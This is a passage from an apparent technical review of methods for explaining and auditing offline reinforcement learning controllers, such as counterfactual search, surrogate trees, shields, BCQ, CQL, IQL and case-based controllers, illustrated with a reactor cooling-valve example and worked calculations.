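Generated states may be impossible, whereas recorded states actually occurred. In another game, the generator drew two submarines although the training data never contained more than one. That error is easy to see, but an operator might not notice that a generated list of reactor readings violates the chemistry.

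If a state consists of separate readings with a limited number of values, a program can search for counterfactuals exactly. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, start from the current state and change one reading by one step at a time, asking the policy for its action after each change. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical readings, plus one for every category that differs, such as a pump being on or off. The search produces two results:

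- The *robustness region* contains all states that the search can reach through single steps without the action changing on the way.
- The *minimal counterfactuals* are the closest states in which the agent acts differently.

The engineer who reran the valve agent with altered readings did a small version of this search by hand. Because the search queries the policy itself, its results match the agent's behaviour exactly, provided the plant has stored the right version. But the meaning of "closest" depends on the units. Halving the feed takes five steps if each step is 10% of the normal feed, but two if each is 25%. With the larger step, a change in feed may replace a change in temperature as the smallest one that alters the recommendation.

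A small robustness region can mean that a decision is fragile or that it is appropriately specific, so an auditor has to know the task to judge it. In a game in which a taxi collects passengers, a fully trained agent's decision to drive south held in 125 states, while its decision to pick up a passenger held in only three, which differed only in the passenger's destination. The small region is appropriate here because picking someone up makes sense only where they are standing. In a different game, Elashkin and Grumberg found an agent whose decision to move forward held in just two states, and they considered it fragile.

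The method has not yet been tested with users. A reactor would also be harder to search than these games, because engineers would have to round continuous readings to discrete steps, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of readings. A shortened version of the search stops at the nearest counterfactuals, which saves time but leaves the rest of the region unexplored.

### Causal chains

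People often explain an action by what it makes possible later. In an *opportunity chain*, one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water freezes, and a driver slips on the ice. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analysed 240 explanations that people wrote about an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, and found that the explanations frequently referred to a future action.

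The method it proposes combines three components. A decision tree imitates the agent and supplies the readings behind the current action. A causal graph links actions to the variables they affect, and those variables to the reward. A neural network trained on the agent's past play predicts which later action the current one will enable. For example, the method might explain that the agent is training soldiers because it has fewer than the optimal 18, that this will enable an attack, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

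Each of the 90 participants in the user study saw three scenarios: one without explanations, one with an ordinary causal chain and one with a chain that included the later action. In the first two scenarios below, they predicted the agent's next action. In the building task, they worked alongside the agent and had to choose which of their own actions would best support it.

| Scenario | Correct without explanation | Correct with the later action included |
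|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 80% |
| Joint building task | 46% | 81% |

Including the later action significantly improved on the ordinary causal chain only in the joint building task, from 50% to 81%. That task most resembles an operator's situation, because the operator's own next steps determine whether a recommendation works. If an explanation says that 60% now allows a return to 50% before the feed increases, an operator who doesn't intend to make that return can reject the advice. An auditor can later check whether the return happened and whether the temperature held.

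Errors in the causal graph carry over into the explanation. If the graph has no link between strong cooling and the build-up of unreacted material, no chain will include one. A chain can also describe the plant correctly but give the wrong reason for the agent's action. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* criticizes an earlier method on these grounds, because its equations modelled the environment and so explained why an action would be a good idea instead of why the agent had chosen it. The decision tree is meant to correct this, but it is itself an approximation.

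### Surrogate trees and readable policies

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated policy. To build one, engineers run the agent, record the state and action at every step, and train a decision tree to predict the action from the state. Each path through the tree is a rule that a person can read. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) introduced PolicyExplainer, which uses such a tree to answer three questions about an agent: why it took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. One test case was an agent that recommends drugs for HIV patients based on readings such as the number of infected cells. In a study with non-experts in reinforcement learning, Mishra and colleagues found that PolicyExplainer's visual display promoted trust and understanding better than a text-based method.

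The tree's rule may differ from the agent's. Across six test environments, the trees in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* predicted the agent's action correctly between 68% and 97% of the time. The summary graphs of Shefin and colleagues did so 63% of the time under normal conditions, and between 32% and 43% of the time for agents that were under attack or had safety protection added. On the grid tasks of Marzari and colleagues, with about 8,600 decisions a month, even a tree that was 97% accurate would give the wrong action for some 260 decisions. Those errors may well cluster in the unusual states that investigators ask about, because ordinary operation provides few examples of them for training the tree.

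An auditor can at least check whether the tree and the agent agree on a given decision. If they disagree, the tree does not explain that decision. If they agree, that does not prove the tree shows why the agent made it, since the tree may output 60% based on the temperature alone while the agent also responds to the feed.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to written explanations. A user asks when the agent will take a particular action, and a language model turns the question into a database query over the agent's recorded decisions. Software then sorts the readings into levels such as low and high, groups similar cases, and fills a template with the most frequent conditions. Terra and colleagues also tried language models for this last step, but the models dropped some of the information.

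The text was evaluated by converting it back into rules, then measuring how often the rules chose the same action as the agent and how well they performed in its place. In a simulation of seven mobile phone base stations, the agent adjusts the tilt of the antennas to balance coverage (weight 0.6) against signal quality (weight 0.4).

| Controller | Actions matching the agent's | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
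| Original agent | 100% | 11.08 |
| Rules from detailed text (six levels per reading) | 80% | 10.10 |
| Rules from simple text (two levels per reading) | 70% | 10.88 |

The simpler rules matched the agent less often but earned more reward, so good performance is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. The evaluation was entirely computational, so it doesn't show whether people understand the text or make better decisions with it. Terra and colleagues cite research in which people preferred textual explanations to graphical ones, and other research in which textual explanations led people to rely on AI too much.

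The gap disappears if the readable model makes the decisions itself. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that learn a surrogate, half of which are trees. The readable policies include sets of rules, decision trees, equations and short programs. The largest group (20 works) divides a task into named sub-tasks, such as "cool down" and "hold temperature" for a reactor. An auditor can then read the policy that produced the recommendation. The loss in performance depends on the task. The simple antenna rules lost about 2% of the reward, but rules derived in the same way for a simulated moon landing matched only about 41% of the agent's actions and performed badly. A tree with thousands of branches is exact but too large for anyone to read as a whole.

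### Explaining a shield

A *shield* is a component that blocks actions whose risk is too high and lets the agent choose among the rest. It needs a model of the process that gives the probability of each next state, and a safety rule such as "the temperature never exceeds the limit". Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action over the next h steps as

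risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The risk of a next state, risk(s′, h − 1), is the probability of breaking the safety rule from there even if all later actions are the safest available.

In the valve example, suppose an opening of 95% has a 10% chance of leading to a state with a 30% risk, and otherwise leads to a state with a 1% risk. Its total risk is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 3.9%. If an opening of 80% has only a 2% chance of leading to the riskier state, its total risk is about 1.6%. With a risk limit of 2%, the shield allows the 80% opening and blocks the 95% one.

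A shield usually takes the form of a large table that lists the allowed actions for every state, which gives no reasons. Rieder and colleagues explain it on three levels, which they illustrate with a vehicle four metres behind an obstacle:

1. A decision tree classifies the state. In a *safe* state all actions are within the limit, in a *critical* state only some are, in a *dangerous* state none are, and in an *unsafe* state the violation has already happened. The vehicle's state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
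2. Another tree shows which actions the shield allows in states of this kind. Only braking is allowed, because the distance is below 5 metres.
3. For a blocked action, a third tree traces the most likely ways in which it would end in a violation. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be two metres from the obstacle at the next step, and even braking will then come too late.

The third level provides information about the future that attribution scores cannot, and it shows the operator a sequence of events to compare with their own experience. The trees on the first two levels reproduce the shield exactly, so they don't have the fidelity problem of a surrogate.

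| Simulated task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in second-level trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane road, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The trees stay small partly because engineers supplied useful quantities, such as the remaining distance before the vehicle has to brake. Rieder and colleagues note that another such quantity would shrink the first-level tree for the three-lane road considerably, but that finding it takes more knowledge of the task.

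They measured how understandable the explanations are only by counting nodes, and they leave a user study to future work. A tree with 57 nodes has 29 endpoints, about three times as many as the large trees in Narayanan and colleagues' maze experiment. An operator who wants to understand one decision has to follow only one path, but an engineer approving the shield would need to read the whole tree.

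In an audit, the shield explains why an action is forbidden but not why the agent chose one permitted action over another. If openings of 50%, 60% and 80% are all within the limit, the choice of 60% needs another explanation. The calculated risk is also only as accurate as the process model. For a reactor, engineers would have to simplify the chemistry into a finite number of states and estimate the probabilities from a simulator or from plant data, which may contain nothing about a 95% opening.

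### Accurate explanations of an untried action

Suppose the designers remove the restriction and the agent recommends 95% again. Feature attribution could correctly attribute the recommendation to the high temperature. Reward decomposition could show that the gain on temperature outweighs the energy penalty, and a counterfactual search could show that the agent would have recommended 80% at a slightly lower temperature. A surrogate tree could reproduce the choice with a short rule, and a causal chain could describe how strong cooling allows the valve to close again soon. All of these explanations could pass a fidelity test, and an operator might find them convincing.

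An auditor could not learn from any of these methods that operators had never opened the valve to 95% in this state. The methods describe how the agent reached its recommendation, and an agent can reach an untried action the same way it reaches a familiar one. A shield might block the 95% opening, but it would be relying on its process model, whose prediction for that opening may be just as untested. To find out whether the action has worked before, the auditor has to search the plant's records for times when someone took it and check what happened next.

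## Keeping the agent close to logged actions

Designers can also discourage or prohibit an agent from recommending openings that operators never used. Researchers developed these methods because agents that learn from a fixed log often fail without them. Each method also produces numbers that an auditor can check, although auditing was not its purpose.

### Extrapolation error

*Extrapolation error* is the error in the learned value of an action that the log contains rarely or not at all. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trace it to three causes, all of which could affect the valve agent:

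- *Absent data.* This is the problem at 95%, where the log has no cases.
- *Model bias.* The ten cases at 80% are a small sample of what can follow. If the cooling water happened to be very cold in most of them, the learned value will be wrong for an ordinary day.
- *Training mismatch.* Training gives every row equal weight, so the function fits 50%, with 120 cases, more closely than 80%, even if the agent later opens the valve to 80% most of the time.

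This error can occur even when the data are good. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm on identical data from a simulated one-legged robot. One agent controlled the robot while the other learned only from the recordings, and the second did much worse in every trial. In another test, the offline agent learned from a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon moved away from the expert's actions because it overestimated the value of others, and it failed to learn the task.

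### Six methods applied to the valve

The table shows six methods applied to the reactor that is 4 °C above its set point. Without any of them, the agent recommends an opening of 95%. The calculations start from the Q-values given earlier (10, 12, 15 and 20 for openings of 50%, 60%, 80% and 95%), although in practice most of the methods would also change how the agent arrives at these values.

| Method | Setting | Recommended opening | What an auditor can check |
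|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 50% | Whether the policy's choices match the logged shares |
| BCQ | Threshold 0.3 | 60% | The threshold and the logged share of each action |
| BCQ | Threshold 0.05 | 80% | The same |
| SPIBB | Minimum of 20 cases | 60% (probability 0.95) or 80% (0.05) | The number of cases for each action and the baseline policy |
| TD3+BC | Default weight | 95% | How much predicted value outweighed the distance |
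| Conservative Q-learning | Weight 1 | 60% | How far training moved each value |
| Implicit Q-learning | Weight 1 | 80% in most cases | How much each logged row counted in training |

*Imitation*, or behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the logged action without using the reward. It maximizes the average of log π(a|s) over the logged state-action pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. For the valve, the best fit reproduces the logged shares of 60%, 35% and 5%, so its most likely recommendation is the 50% opening, which has the lowest learned value. If engineers fit the policy by squared error instead, it outputs the average logged opening of 55%, which no operator used in this state.

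### Limiting the available actions

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced for continuous settings, generates candidate actions that resemble logged ones, adjusts each within a small range and picks the one with the highest Q-value. For a fixed list of actions, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced the generator with a threshold τ:

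π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those where G(a|s) / max G(·|s) > τ

G is a network's estimate of the behaviour policy, and the ratio is each action's estimated probability divided by that of the most common action. If G matches the log, the ratios are 1 for 50%, 0.58 for 60%, 0.08 for 80% and 0 for 95%. The threshold of 0.3 that Fujimoto and colleagues used allows only 50% and 60%, and the agent recommends 60% because its Q-value is higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 also allows 80%. A threshold of 0 removes the restriction, and a threshold of 1 makes the agent imitate the operators.

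An auditor should recompute the ratios from the log, because G may be a poor guess at what operators would do in an unusual state. The ratio also doesn't reflect the number of cases behind it. If a state occurs only twice in the log, once with an opening of 50% and once with 95%, both ratios are 1, so BCQ could recommend 95% based on a single case.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB, 2017) takes the existing practice as a baseline and departs from it only where the data contain enough cases. If an action has fewer cases than a set minimum, the new policy copies its baseline probability. The remaining probability goes to the best of the actions that meet the minimum.

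With a minimum of 20 cases, the valve agent keeps the 80% setting at its logged probability of 0.05 and the 95% setting at zero. It gives the remaining 0.95 to the 60% setting, which has a higher Q-value than 50%. One recommendation in twenty is therefore still 80%, because operators chose it that often and the agent has too little data to change that probability. An auditor needs the case counts to tell whether such a recommendation is a copied habit or a deliberate improvement.

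The minimum can greatly affect what the agent recommends. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a minimum of ten in its experiments. The 80% opening just meets that, so the agent would recommend it every time, but with one fewer case it would go back to recommending 60% nearly always. The paper also describes a variant that can drop a rare action but never make it more frequent. If 80% had a Q-value of 8, this variant would stop recommending it.

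A theorem for SPIBB shows that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a small, calculable margin worse than the baseline. The theorem requires case counts, which are easy to obtain when states repeat exactly. States measured by temperature and concentration almost never repeat exactly, so engineers have to group similar states or estimate the counts. Fujimoto and colleagues left SPIBB out of their comparison because it lacked a complete implementation for such settings.

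### Penalizing distance

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep all actions available but penalize the agent for its distance from the log. Their method, TD3+BC, adds an imitation term to an existing algorithm called TD3. Averaged over the log, the policy maximizes

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the recommended action and a the logged one. The weight λ equals a constant α, 2.5 by default, divided by the average size of the Q-values. For the valve, that average is 10.95, so λ is about 0.23. On a scale from −1 (closed) to 1 (fully open), the four openings score as follows.

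| Valve opening | Weighted Q-value | Average squared distance from logged openings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.28 | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 2.74 | 0.03 | 2.71 |
| 80% | 3.42 | 0.27 | 3.15 |
| 95% | 4.57 | 0.66 | 3.90 |

The penalty for 95% is about 20 times the penalty for 60%, but the inflated Q-value outweighs it. The agent would prefer 60% only if the constant α fell below about 0.86, and it would not choose 80% at any value of α. In real training, the estimate of 20 might not arise. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, TD3 uses the smaller of two value estimates to reduce overestimation. The penalty also restrains the later actions on which each value depends, but it never rules an action out. An auditor can compare the two terms for the recommended opening and its alternatives to check whether a value with no data behind it outweighed a large distance from the logged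 action.

Fujimoto and Gu also report that, with every offline method they tested, a policy with a good average score could still do badly in individual episodes, and its performance depended on exactly when training stopped. Policies trained by trial and error were much steadier. For a safety-critical plant, an auditor should therefore ask for the worst test runs as well as the average.

### Changing the values

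*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) corrects the Q-values instead of restricting the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training error, which measures how poorly the Q-values fit the logged rewards and next states. In its common form, the agent minimizes the average over the log of

w · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Σₐ b(a|s) · Q(s, a)] + ½ · (training error)²

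Here b(a|s) is the logged share of action a, and w sets the strength. The first part of the bracket grows with the highest Q-value in the state, so training pushes that value down. The second part pushes up the values of logged actions in proportion to how often they occur. In the valve example, the first part initially lowers almost only the value of the 95% action, which keeps falling because no logged row contains that action and so the second part doesn't raise its value.

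If the data alone would give the three logged openings values of 10, 12 and 15, setting w = 1 changes those values to about 10.6, 11.5 and 10.8, and the agent recommends the 60% opening. With w = 0.1, the value for 80% stays at about 13.5, and the agent recommends that opening instead.

The value for 50% has risen above what the data support. This is consistent with the proof by Kumar and colleagues, which shows that a large enough w makes the policy's expected value unlikely to be overestimated but gives no such assurance for single actions. Q-values from CQL are deliberately distorted, so an auditor who compares predicted with actual rewards will find errors even when the method works as designed. The record should include the values before and after the correction.

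*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids the question of what a 95% opening is worth. It never evaluates an action that is missing from the log. As *HOFLON* explains, it learns a value V(s) for each state by minimizing

|q − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

over logged actions, where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With q = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions, 10.95 for the valve. With q = 0.9, actions better than V count nine times as much as worse ones, and V rises to 12.1. The agent uses this figure instead of the unsupported 20 when it evaluates earlier actions that lead to this state.

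IQL then trains a policy to imitate the log, but weights each row by exp(η · (Q − V)) so that better actions count more. Setting η = 0 gives plain imitation, while η = 1 gives the ten cases at 80% a combined 70% of the total weight. The version of IQL in *HOFLON* fits the policy by weighted squared error, so it would recommend the weighted average, about 73%. An auditor could list the rows that contributed most to this recommendation and find that none of them shows a valve at 73%.

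### Results from simulated plants

*HOFLON* chooses its actions by a search at each step, using the score

Q(s, a) − λ₁ · φ(s, a) − λ₂ · (a − previous action)²

The term φ measures how unfamiliar a combination of state and action is. It comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Because it is trained on the log, the autoencoder reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The last term discourages abrupt changes. Over 100 simulated start-ups of a polymer reactor, HOFLON earned an average total reward of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for IQL and 10,135 for the automatic controllers that produced the log.

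Chan and colleagues later examined how much the unfamiliarity penalty contributed. At one logged start-up state, it varied by 0.024 across all possible actions, while the predicted return varied by 247. The penalty could therefore change which action was chosen only when several actions had almost equal predicted returns. It still mattered because the model predicts the same return for whole ranges of actions, and 4 of 15 runs failed without the penalty while none failed with it. Multiplying the penalty's weight by 10,000 raised the lowest total reward from 12,411 to 13,013. HOFLON spent a median of 35% of its steps in the first 20 hours outside the region the data covered, although an auditor reading only the formula would have assumed it was held close to the log. Auditors therefore need to measure the formula's terms during operation, and they can run the controller without the penalty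 to see its effect.

Chan and colleagues propose a controller that replaces both the value model and the autoencoder with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every action. The controller maximizes μ − κσ, minus a small penalty for abrupt changes. With κ = 3, an action with a predicted return of 200 and a standard deviation of 20 scores 140 before the penalty, which is lower than the 148 for a familiar action with a predicted return of 160 and a standard deviation of 4.

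A bound relates the controller's performance to historical operation:

V(new) ≥ V(historical) − E[2κσ(s, a) + change penalty] / (1 − γ)

The average E runs over the states that the new controller visits and the actions that the historical controllers would have taken there. The controller can therefore lose little if it stays in states where the model's predictions for the usual actions have low uncertainty. But the bound is loose. On logged runs held out of training, the median σ was 4.3. If σ had this value everywhere, with κ = 3 and γ = 0.9, the controller could lose up to 258 in discounted return, compared with the total of about 500 for holding the reactor exactly at its set points. Chan and colleagues call the bound a heuristic justification, not a guarantee, because it assumes that the true return lies within κσ of the prediction in every state visited.

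An auditor can check σ for each recommendation, but σ depends on the choice of model. A second Gaussian process predicted held-out returns as well as the first. But with κ between 0.5 and 2, its controller was typically outside the data the whole time after the first 20 hours, whereas the first model's controller was never outside it in that period. With κ = 3, the second model's controller stayed within the data almost throughout but kept the reactor 2 K too hot.

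*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* starts with a policy learned from the log and then corrects its recommendations. A separate model c predicts the deviation from the set points, and the system moves the action a small step η in the direction that lowers it:

corrected action = a − η · ∇c(s, a)

The model is *convex* in the action, meaning its curve has a single valley, so the steps cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. The table gives average scores for three tasks on a simulated polymer reactor. A score of 0 matches the worst logged run, and 100 matches the best.

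| Controller | Start-up | Change to a hotter product setting | Change back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

On the last task, plain imitation did almost as badly as the worst logged run because it had learned the sluggish responses that made up most of the log. The correction helped imitation greatly and IQL very little, although it raised IQL's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1.

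The correction has no term for closeness to logged actions, so it can move a recommendation away from anything operators did. It also depends on the model: an ordinary network predicted the deviations much better than the convex one (R² of 0.99 against 0.73) but gave worse control, and the two often differed on whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. A record of only the final action would not show any of this, so the auditor needs the original recommendation as well as the corrected one.

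### Adjusting the distance in use

All these methods have a setting that controls how far the agent may depart from the log, and engineers normally have to fix it before they can see the results on the plant. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the user change it during operation. They train one policy that takes the setting λ as an extra input and maximizes

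λ · (predicted return) − (1 − λ) · (distance from past behaviour)

for many values of λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the policy imitates past practice, and at 1 it considers only the predicted return. Operators can start at 0, raise the setting gradually and turn it back if the plant behaves badly or the advice becomes too strange.

The advice can change abruptly as λ increases. With the valve's Q-values and the squared distance used in TD3+BC, the best of the four openings jumps directly from 60% to 95%. An auditor needs to know what λ was at the time of each recommendation and who set it. Otherwise, two different recommendations from the same policy in the same state would look like an error.

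*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, by Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), replaces the user's judgement with a statistical test. The method samples many models of the process that are plausible given the log, and compares the usual action with the proposed one in each. It chooses the proposed action only if the usual one does at least as well in a small enough share of the models, with the limit set by a chosen risk level. Suppose the usual valve opening of 50% does at least as well as the proposed 80% in 3% of the models. The agent recommends 80% if the risk level is 5%, but stays at 50% if it is 1%.

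This gives an auditor a clear record of the action replaced, the strength of the evidence and the risk level for each departure. The test covers the uncertainty from having few cases, but not faults in the log itself, such as a reading that influenced the operators but that the plant never stored.

### What a tight tie costs

Keeping an agent very close to logged actions can prevent it from improving on past practice. When Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on nine Atari games, it outperformed every other offline method they compared. On most games, however, it only matched the agent that had generated the log, when that agent played without its added random moves. The researchers describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to real learning.

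The possible gain depends on the log. Fujimoto and Gu compared imitation with TD3+BC on logs of different quality from the simulated one-legged robot, where an expert scores about 100.

| Source of the log | Imitation | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| A half-trained agent | 30.0 | 99.5 |
| An expert | 111.5 | 112.2 |

Learning which actions were better more than tripled the score with the mediocre log, but the expert log left almost no room for improvement. The log of random actions did not give either method enough to learn from.

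The plant simulations above used logs from automatic controllers. *Learning to Staff* (Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used records of human managers moving workers between processing lines over 31,366 warehouse shifts. The task is not safety-critical, but it shows how much room imitation leaves for improvement. In learned simulators, imitation raised throughput by 1.6% over the managers' replayed decisions, imitation with extra training on the best shifts by 2.1%, and offline reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the log by 2.4%.

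Even the 1.6% may be partly an artefact, because the learned policies could respond when the simulator diverged from the real shift and the replayed decisions could not. The fairer comparison is between the learned policies, where reinforcement learning added 0.8 percentage points to plain imitation and 0.3 to imitation of the best shifts. Kujanpää and colleagues consider imitating the best shifts a better starting point for deployment than plain imitation because it trained more reliably and, in preliminary tests, coped better with unfamiliar states. It also gives an auditor a definite list of shifts to inspect.

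Keeping the agent close to logged actions can also sacrifice almost no reward. When Chan and colleagues reduced κ from 3 to 0.5, the controller left the data much more often during start-up, but the median total reward differed by at most 59 in more than 13,000 across the settings they tried. Their controller exceeded the best logged run mainly by combining familiar actions from different runs, so it had little to gain from unfamiliar ones. The loss would be larger at a plant whose operators had all avoided the best setting, because staying close to their actions would keep the agent away from it too.

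### Closeness without precedents

Keeping a policy close to the log does not give an auditor a logged case to look up. Most of the methods limit or penalize a statistical distance between the new policy and the log, which can be small on average even when the policy departs far from the log in one state. Suppose a policy matches the logged opening in 199 of 200 cases and is off by 45 percentage points in the other. Its average squared distance is about the same as that of a policy that is always off by three points. An auditor who receives only the average cannot tell the two policies apart, although the first once recommended 95% where the operator chose 50%.

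According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), if the model makes no approximation errors, CQL underestimates the policy's value by the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the logged one. For a policy that always takes the same action, the divergence is 1/b − 1, where b is the action's share of the log. Always opening the valve to 60% gives 1.9, always opening it to 80% gives 19, and always opening it to 95% gives infinity. An auditor can tell from these numbers that 80% is unusual, but can't use them to identify the ten cases or find out what followed.

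SPIBB with exact counts comes closest to guaranteeing precedents. If the minimum is 20 cases and SPIBB moves probability to the 60% action, at least 20 such cases must exist, and an auditor can retrieve them. However, the method does not select or display any, and it treats them all as equally relevant. In the earlier example with the slow feed pump, all 70 cases at 60% would have counted in favour of the recommendation, although the feed rate was normal in every one.

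A sequence of actions can also be new even when each action is familiar. Suppose that after each of the ten openings to 80%, the operator returned the valve to 50% at the next step. An agent that recommends 80% three times in a row might pass a coverage check at every step if the log contains similar states from other runs. Yet no operator has held the valve at 80% for that long, and the danger grows with time if strong cooling lets unreacted material build up.

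Chan and colleagues measured how often their controllers strayed from the logged data by comparing each state and action with its ten nearest records in the log. Plant staff could show an auditor those ten records and what happened after each, but the researchers used the search only to evaluate the controllers, not to choose actions. The Accountable Offline Controller, by contrast, chooses each action using a small set of logged cases.

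## Supporting a recommendation with logged cases

The most direct way for a controller to support a recommendation with the log is to find the logged case that most resembles the current state and recommend what the operator did then. An auditor who asks for the basis of the recommendation gets that one case, including what happened next. The hard part is deciding which case is most similar.

### Copying the nearest case

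García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that works this way. It stores each case as a state, an action and an estimate of the state's value. In a new state q, it computes the Euclidean distance to every stored state s,

d(q, s) = √[ Σⱼ (qⱼ − sⱼ)² ]

where j runs over the readings, and copies the action of the nearest case. If even the nearest case is farther away than a threshold θ, the state counts as unknown, and a baseline controller that the designers consider safe takes over. This rule would suit an auditor, because it separates recommendations that have a precedent from situations that have none.

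However, the distance can depend on things unrelated to the process. Suppose the reactor is 4 °C above its set point with the feed at half its normal rate, and the log contains two cases.

| | Temperature above set point | Feed | Valve opening | Distance if feed is a fraction | Distance if feed is a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 4 °C | Half | To be decided | | |
| Case A | 4 °C | Normal | 60% | 0.5 | 50 |
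| Case B | 3 °C | Half | 45% | 1 | 1 |

The controller recommends 60% if the plant records the feed as a fraction of normal, and 45% if it records a percentage. Engineers can remove the effect of units by dividing each reading by its usual spread, but then an irrelevant reading, such as the control room's temperature, counts as much as the feed. Euclidean distance also does not reflect whether the reactor is heating or cooling, unless the state includes earlier readings. García and Fernández acknowledge that this distance does not suit many problems, and limited their experiments to tasks where it had already worked.

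*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes a controller that moves a simulated robot arm by copying recorded demonstrations. The controller finds the 13 most similar moments in 1,693 demonstrations, taking at most one from each, and averages the movements that followed, giving closer matches more weight. It completed 91.7% of 2,000 trials, while nine neural networks trained for the same tasks completed between 71.9% and 97.7%. Copying can therefore work well, but the controller's success depended heavily on how it compared situations and how many demonstrations it had.

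| Version of the lookup | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| Full version | 91.7% |
| Copies only the nearest demonstration | 78.6% |
| Has a tenth of the demonstrations | 77.4% |
| Ignores the written instruction | 64.6% |
| Compares raw pixels instead of features from a pretrained network | 57.2% |

A learned measure of similarity can also be much worse than a generic one. In a simpler version of the lookup, the internal features of one robot-control network gave 86.9% before that network's final training on these tasks and 17.9% afterwards. The demonstrations were the same, but the controller retrieved the wrong moments from them.

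Grachev and colleagues propose a check that needs only the log. They hold out some cases, find the eight nearest neighbours of each, and compute

1 − (average squared difference from the neighbours' actions) / (average squared difference from the actions of all cases in the same task)

A score near 1 means that cases the measure rates as similar also had similar actions. The faulty features scored 0.55, while all the others scored between 0.76 and 0.88. An auditor could run the same check on a plant's log before accepting any precedents from it. The check would not show whether the similar actions had similar outcomes.

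### How the Accountable Offline Controller chooses

Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a controller that learns its own measure of similarity and uses several cases for each decision. They define accountability as "the existence of a supportive basis for decision-making", which is narrower than an audit because it does not require anyone to check that the basis is sound. The controller works in six steps:

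1. *Learn the belief space.* A neural network b converts a state, an action and the preceding history into a short list of numbers, the *belief*. A linear function l converts the belief into a predicted value. Engineers train the two together to predict the value of each logged case, usually the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. Cases with similar prospects should then have similar beliefs.
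2. *Propose actions.* In the current state, the controller draws 100 candidate actions at random from the whole permitted range and computes the belief for each.
3. *Surround each candidate with cases.* The *convex hull* of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The controller looks for the logged cases with the smallest hull that contains the candidate, the *minimal hull*. If a belief consists of d numbers, d + 1 cases are enough. To save time, the software searches only among the nearest 2(d + 1) cases.
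4. *Weight the cases.* The controller finds weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and reproduce the candidate's belief as a weighted average of the cases' beliefs. Because l is linear, the same weights give the candidate's value as an average of the cases' values.
5. *Measure the gap.* If no hull contains the candidate, the controller uses the nearest point of the hull instead. The distance to that point is the *corpus residual*.
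6. *Select.* The controller discards candidates with large residuals and recommends the remaining one with the highest value.

In symbols, it chooses the candidate action a that maximizes

Σ w_c · v_c, subject to r(a) ≤ ε

where w_c and v_c are the weight and value of case c, r is the residual and ε is the limit.

In a small example, each belief consists of two numbers, and three logged cases lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values of 8, 12 and 10. The controller compares two candidates.

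| | Candidate at (0.5, 0.3) | Candidate at (0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the three cases | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| Corpus residual | 0 | 0.21 |
| Value from the cases | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Value from the linear function | 10.6 | 12.4 |

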